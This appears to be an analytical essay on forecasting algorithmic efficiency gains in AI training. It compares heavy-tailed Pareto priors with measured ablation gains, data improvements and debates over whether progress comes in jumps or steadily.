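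Nordhaus's distinction between strong and weak tail dominance is also useful for algorithmic gains. A quantity shows strong dominance if it keeps changing as the analyst includes ever rarer events, and weak dominance if it converges, but slowly. The mean gain shows strong dominance at α = 0.7 and weak dominance at α = 1.1, while the median and the expected logarithm show neither.

Nordhaus also notes that an infinite expectation need not affect the best policy, for example if no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes. A laboratory that would act the same way after a gain of 1,000 as after a gain of a million can count both as 1,000, which makes the mean 24 at α = 0.7. A forecaster worried about harm from very rapid progress is closer to Weitzman's position, because the harm might keep growing with the gain.

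### Caps on efficiency gains

Training efficiency has an upper limit because training a model always takes some computation, but the limits we can be certain of are too high to be useful. A model that took 10^25 operations to train cannot take less than one, so no gain can exceed a factor of 10^25. With that cap and α = 0.7, the mean gain is still a factor of about 74 million.

Limits on parts of the training process are tighter. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level program that carries out the arithmetic on a chip. If it already runs at 50% of the chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed. They also point out that when two necessary processes each use compute, progress on only one of them eventually stops helping. If an innovation affects 90% of the compute, the total gain cannot exceed a factor of 10, even if that part comes to need no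 compute. If the gain on the affected part follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7, its mean is infinite, but the mean total gain is only a factor of 3.3.

A completely new way of training might avoid such limits. Estimates of the overall limit are mostly expert guesses. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, for example, relied partly on interviews about how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. Its author calls the estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and agrees with a commenter that the uncertainty is much wider than the model allowed for.

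The table shows what different caps do to the forecasts at α = 0.7, if larger gains simply cannot occur.

| Largest possible gain | Chance that a gain exceeds 10 | Expected orders of magnitude | Median best of 20 draws | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 0.54 | 42 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 19% | 0.60 | 93 | 16 |
| One million | 20% | 0.62 | 125 | 145 |
| None | 20% | 0.62 | 125 | infinite |

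A forecaster who needs the mean still has to judge how high the cap could be, even when averaging over several possible caps. If caps of a thousand, a million and a billion are equally likely, the mean is about 440, and the highest cap accounts for 88% of it. The cap matters much less for the median best of 20 draws, which is between 93 and 125 under all three.

A cap also makes the forecast depend on past progress. With a cap of 1,000 and a current record of 50, the chance that a new record is at least ten times the old one is 9%, down from 20% without a cap. The chance is zero once the record passes 100, because a tenfold improvement would exceed the cap.

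If the limit applies to total efficiency, each gain reduces the improvement that remains possible. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If the total possible improvement from 2019 had been a factor of one million, a factor of about 1,400 would remain. At α = 0.7, the mean of the next gain would have fallen from 145 to 18, but the chance of a gain above ten would still be 19%.

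## How the prior compares with measured algorithmic gains

No single Pareto distribution fits the gains in AI training efficiency that researchers have measured. Most individual changes to a training method save less than a third of the compute, but the switch to the Transformer architecture may have cut it by a factor of several hundred. A tail index of 0.7 predicts too few small gains, and an index high enough to match them makes a gain as large as the Transformer's almost impossible.

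### What single changes contributed

The most detailed measurements come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to explain an earlier estimate that methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They mainly used ablation experiments, in which they replaced one component of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well.

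The experiments used a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They measured performance by the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word. The gains below are for reaching a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached. The experiments included several learning rates for each version, because a badly chosen rate can make a good component look poor.

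| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the signal before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | below 1.05 |
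| AdamW instead of Adam as the optimiser | about 1 |

Five of the seven gains are below 1.5, and the median is 1.17. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, Gundlach and colleagues take a gain of about 2 from earlier research instead of testing the models themselves.

The combined gains were smaller than the product of the separate gains, although most forecasts assume that gains multiply. Based on that assumption, an early-style Transformer with four of the older components would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed 1.33 times as much. For an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. The researchers suggest that modern components work well together, so a single old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in the old model it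 came from.

The size of this shortfall is uncertain. The factor of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues got 2.7 when they compared individual training runs. On a logarithmic scale, the four changes delivered 23% of the predicted improvement by the first method and 78% by the second. A forecaster who adds up orders of magnitude will overstate progress either way.

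### Gains that grow with compute

All the small gains together come to less than a factor of ten, far short of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two innovations whose gains depend on training compute.

The first is the Transformer itself. They trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted this curve to the best results at each level of compute C:

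loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a).

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Its advantage widens from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the curves give a gain of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early Transformers.

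The second innovation is a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. Kaplan scaling, a rule from 2020, favoured model size too heavily. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 corrected this by increasing both equally. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that puts the gain from this correction at almost exactly 1 for 10^19 operations, 1.2 for 10^20, 3.7 for the 2023 budget and about 7 for 10^23. This assumes that developers followed the first rule and then the second, which is unclear for many models.

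Multiplying these two gains by a factor of 2.6 from all other changes gives a total gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of that total, and the two scale-dependent innovations together account for 88%.

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation. The research group Epoch AI points out in an essay on software progress that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The essay discusses an earlier version of the paper, in which the total gain was over 20,000 at 10^23 operations.

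Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the gap between the two exponents. When they held the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed and made the gap 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical error on the exponents is much smaller than this 25% change. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings for large ones might reduce the gap.

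The estimate of the Transformer's gain at 2017 levels of compute is better supported. The curves give a gain of about 77, and the paper cites two other estimates, one of 60 and one of 20 to 50.

### Testing the prior on these numbers

If every innovation were a draw from the Pareto prior with α = 0.7, only a quarter of gains would be below 1.5. All seven ablation results are below 2, and the chance of that in seven independent draws is about 1 in 800. The results are not fully independent, since two concern normalisation and two concern the same optimiser, but this overlap cannot explain such a large mismatch.

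The median is below 1.5 only if α exceeds ln 2 / ln 1.5 ≈ 1.71. The table compares several values of α with the measured gains. The last row uses the α that puts about five in seven gains below 1.5.

| Tail index α | Median gain | Share of gains below 1.5 | Chance of a gain above 7.9 | Above 77 | Above 352 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 25% | 24% | 1 in 21 | 1 in 61 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 33% | 13% | 1 in 77 | 1 in 352 |
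| 1.7 | 1.5 | 50% | 3% | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 3.1 | 1.25 | 72% | 0.2% | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 78 million |

A Pareto distribution with α = 1.7 fits tolerably well at the scale of the experiments. It gives a gain of 7.9 a 3% chance per draw, so one such gain among a few dozen innovations would be unremarkable. The same distribution fails at the scale of 2023 models, because a gain of 352 would occur about once in 21,000 draws. Uncertainty about the extrapolation isn't enough to explain this failure. If the exponent gap were 25% smaller and the whole reduction fell on the Transformer, its gain would be about 50, which still has a chance of only 1 in 800 per draw.

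The prior can also be tested against the total gain. At α = 0.7, an average innovation contributes 0.62 orders of magnitude, so six would exceed the whole reconstructed gain of 3,360. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 innovations in the training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine of them needed negligible compute to develop, mostly because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently on the hardware. If the other 27 were draws with α = 0.7, they would add up to about 17 orders of magnitude, compared with the 3.5 that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct.

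The prior does better on the largest gain. At α = 0.7, the median for the largest of 27 draws is about 190, reasonably close to the measured 352. So an index taken from patents or licences predicts the size of the largest innovation fairly well, but predicts the rest very poorly.

The gains could instead follow a mixture, in which most innovations bring small gains and a few come from a much heavier tail. That tail can't be estimated reliably, because only two of the gains from Gundlach and colleagues are clearly above 2, the 3.7 from Chinchilla scaling and the 352 from the Transformer. With a threshold of 2, the Hill estimate of the tail index is 0.35, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.96, just below one. If the Transformer's gain is 77 instead of 352, the upper end rises to 1.3. Rare innovations might therefore have an infinite mean gain, but the evidence consists of two observations,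 one of which is an extrapolation.

### Gains from better data

The ablations don't cover changes in training data, which may have mattered more than model design. Gundlach and colleagues judge that most historical web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, though they mention a claim that one newer dataset gives a tenfold gain.

Other researchers compared data and models directly in experiments published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe (the model's design and its settings) and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, progress in data was worth a factor of 12.0 and progress in recipes a factor of 3.7.

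They conclude that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But their growth rates suggest some overlap. If the 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gains were independent, they would multiply to a 44-fold gain. Replacing the 2019 recipe and data with those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. On a logarithmic scale, that is 71% of the 44-fold gain, close to the 67% that Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM.

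The result may not carry over to the largest models. Careful selection of text helps small models more because they have little capacity to spare, and large models need so much text that strict filtering can leave too little. The result also depends on the benchmark, since different data would improve scores on a programming test.

These experiments also make it harder to say what counts as one innovation. Building a modern text collection involves many decisions about which pages to gather, how to extract the text and which filters to apply. Splitting a gain into parts raises the number of innovations but leaves the sum of their logarithms unchanged, so the Hill estimate rises. With a threshold of 1, the estimate is 0.40 if the factor of 12.0 is a single innovation, but 2.4 if it is six yearly steps of 1.51. The same progress can therefore imply an infinite or a finite mean, depending on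 how an analyst divides it.

Some changes also made performance worse. Models trained on The Pile, a large collection from 22 sources, did much worse on these benchmarks than models trained on the older and smaller OpenWebText. A Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 cannot represent a new method that performs worse than the old one.

### Other evidence on the size of steps

Barnett's list is the obvious starting point for a larger sample, but it gives the compute that researchers used to develop each innovation, not the gain it brought. Barnett suggests estimating those gains as future work. The list also covers only innovations used in successful models and leaves out those that companies keep secret.

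*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that leading companies frequently find gains of about 1.2, sometimes gains of about 2, and once in a while gains of about 10. If 1.2 is the median, a Pareto distribution starting at 1 has α = 3.8. It would produce a gain of 2 in one draw out of 14, but a gain of 10 only once in about 6,300 draws, which is much rarer than Amodei describes. His description therefore has the same pattern as the ablations, with a small typical gain and a heavier tail than that gain would suggest. His description also includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware, which the ablations exclude.

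Large gains also come from changes other than model design. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, a roughly 33-fold gain. These figures exclude the compute used to train BERT. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training models to reason at length before answering improved them as much as ten times more pretraining compute would. Those models need much more compute each time someone uses them.

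A few gains of 10 or more can be consistent with a thin tail, depending on how many attempts there were, which nobody knows. At α = 1.7, one innovation in 50 exceeds 10, so four such gains would be normal among 200 attempts but surprising among 20.

Public contests to train a model as fast as possible provide step sizes from many participants working on the same task. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* mentions a 9% speed gain in one such contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, that came only from a new version of the programming library. These contests measure training time on particular hardware, so their step sizes mix better algorithms with better use of the chips. A list of records also omits every idea that failed to set one.

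For longer periods, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so that GPT-2 cost in 2019. The author roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to optimising the code for its hardware and 8 to better data. The factors other than cheaper hardware multiply to 100, well below the factor of 700 that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the fall in training compute alone. The author has no experience of training language models and offers the split only as a plausibility check.

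### Why a fitted exponent would mean little

A tail index fitted to these gains depends on the level of compute at which the Transformer's gain is evaluated, even if the list of innovations stays the same. The nine gains are the seven ablation results, the gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, and the Transformer's gain. At a loss of 5.3, the measurements imply a gain of about 6 for the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, and the Hill estimate with a threshold of 1 is 2.1. At 2023 levels of compute, the Transformer's gain becomes 352 and the estimate falls to 1.1, with a standard error of 0.36. The estimate would fall below one if the Transformer's gain passed about 670.

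The gain from a component also depends on the rest of the model, so ablating it from a modern model gives a different figure from the one researchers would have found when they first introduced it. An analyst who uses ablation results as the draws is therefore sampling from a different distribution from the one researchers faced.

Selecting only successful ideas removes gains near or below 1, but it may also leave out some large gains. Barnett finds that researchers could have developed about half of the listed innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. An innovation that helps only at large scale would show little benefit in experiments that small. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods reduce performance at small scale and improve it at large scale, in which case a researcher with little compute would discard them.

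### A few jumps or steady progress

Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as more punctuated than smooth, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. They suggest that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably contributed less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

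The view that progress is steady relies mainly on totals. The estimate of 22,000 corresponds to a gain of 2.83 times a year, and Amodei guesses about 4 times a year. Some people who know other areas of computing also expect steady progress. In an online debate about algorithms for problems such as optimisation and graph search, one participant guessed that about 10% of progress on a logarithmic scale comes from big jumps and the other 90% from fairly smooth improvements. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, by contrast, two innovations account for 88% of the progress.

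Estimates of total algorithmic gains are weak evidence against jumps, partly because of how researchers produce them. Epoch AI's essay explains that one such estimate, which its author helped to produce, assumed exponential growth that depended only on time. A model like that returns a steady rate whether or not progress was steady. The rates also vary from about 1.1 to 300 times a year across the estimates that Epoch AI collected, including their margins of error.

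Growth in compute can also make one large innovation look like years of steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simple example. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, and the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018. If they then only train bigger Transformers, a comparison with LSTMs will show efficiency improving by 39% a year for seven years, even though nobody has improved the algorithm since the switch.

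Gundlach and colleagues estimate the size of this effect. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer appears to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, or by a factor of 19 over six years. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. For someone who always trains with 10^16 operations, the whole decade of algorithmic progress may have amounted to a factor of only about 20.

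Jumps are even harder to see in measures of capability, because these combine algorithms with compute. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain equals about three and a half months of compute growth, too little to stand out between two releases. A 10-fold gain equals about 20 months of growth and should be visible if it arrives all at once.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) shows how much compute can dominate such measures. GPT-4.5 scored 54.4 percentage points higher than LLaMA-2-70B on the knowledge test MMLU. According to the paper's statistical model, the difference in scale alone would have produced an even larger gap, but other differences between the two models partly offset the effect of scale. Algorithms mattered more for small models, whose size could be cut greatly with almost no change in performance. Shared progress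 and techniques specific to one company contributed about equally to these cuts.

Google DeepMind's recent results fit the steady view but don't rule out jumps. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development overall, even though AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Many small innovations could produce such a rise, but so could a few old ones whose gains kept growing with compute. The following month, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

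Growing compute cannot fully explain why the gains are so steady. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Data may well improve in many small steps, as people collect and filter more of it.

If most measured progress came from training a few scale-dependent designs with more compute, progress would slow soon after compute stopped growing, until someone found another such design. If it came from many independent improvements, including better data, it could continue for some time on the same hardware. Compute would still matter for finding new ideas, since some of the innovations Barnett studied needed significant compute, and the amount used in their experiments has grown about 2.5-fold each year.
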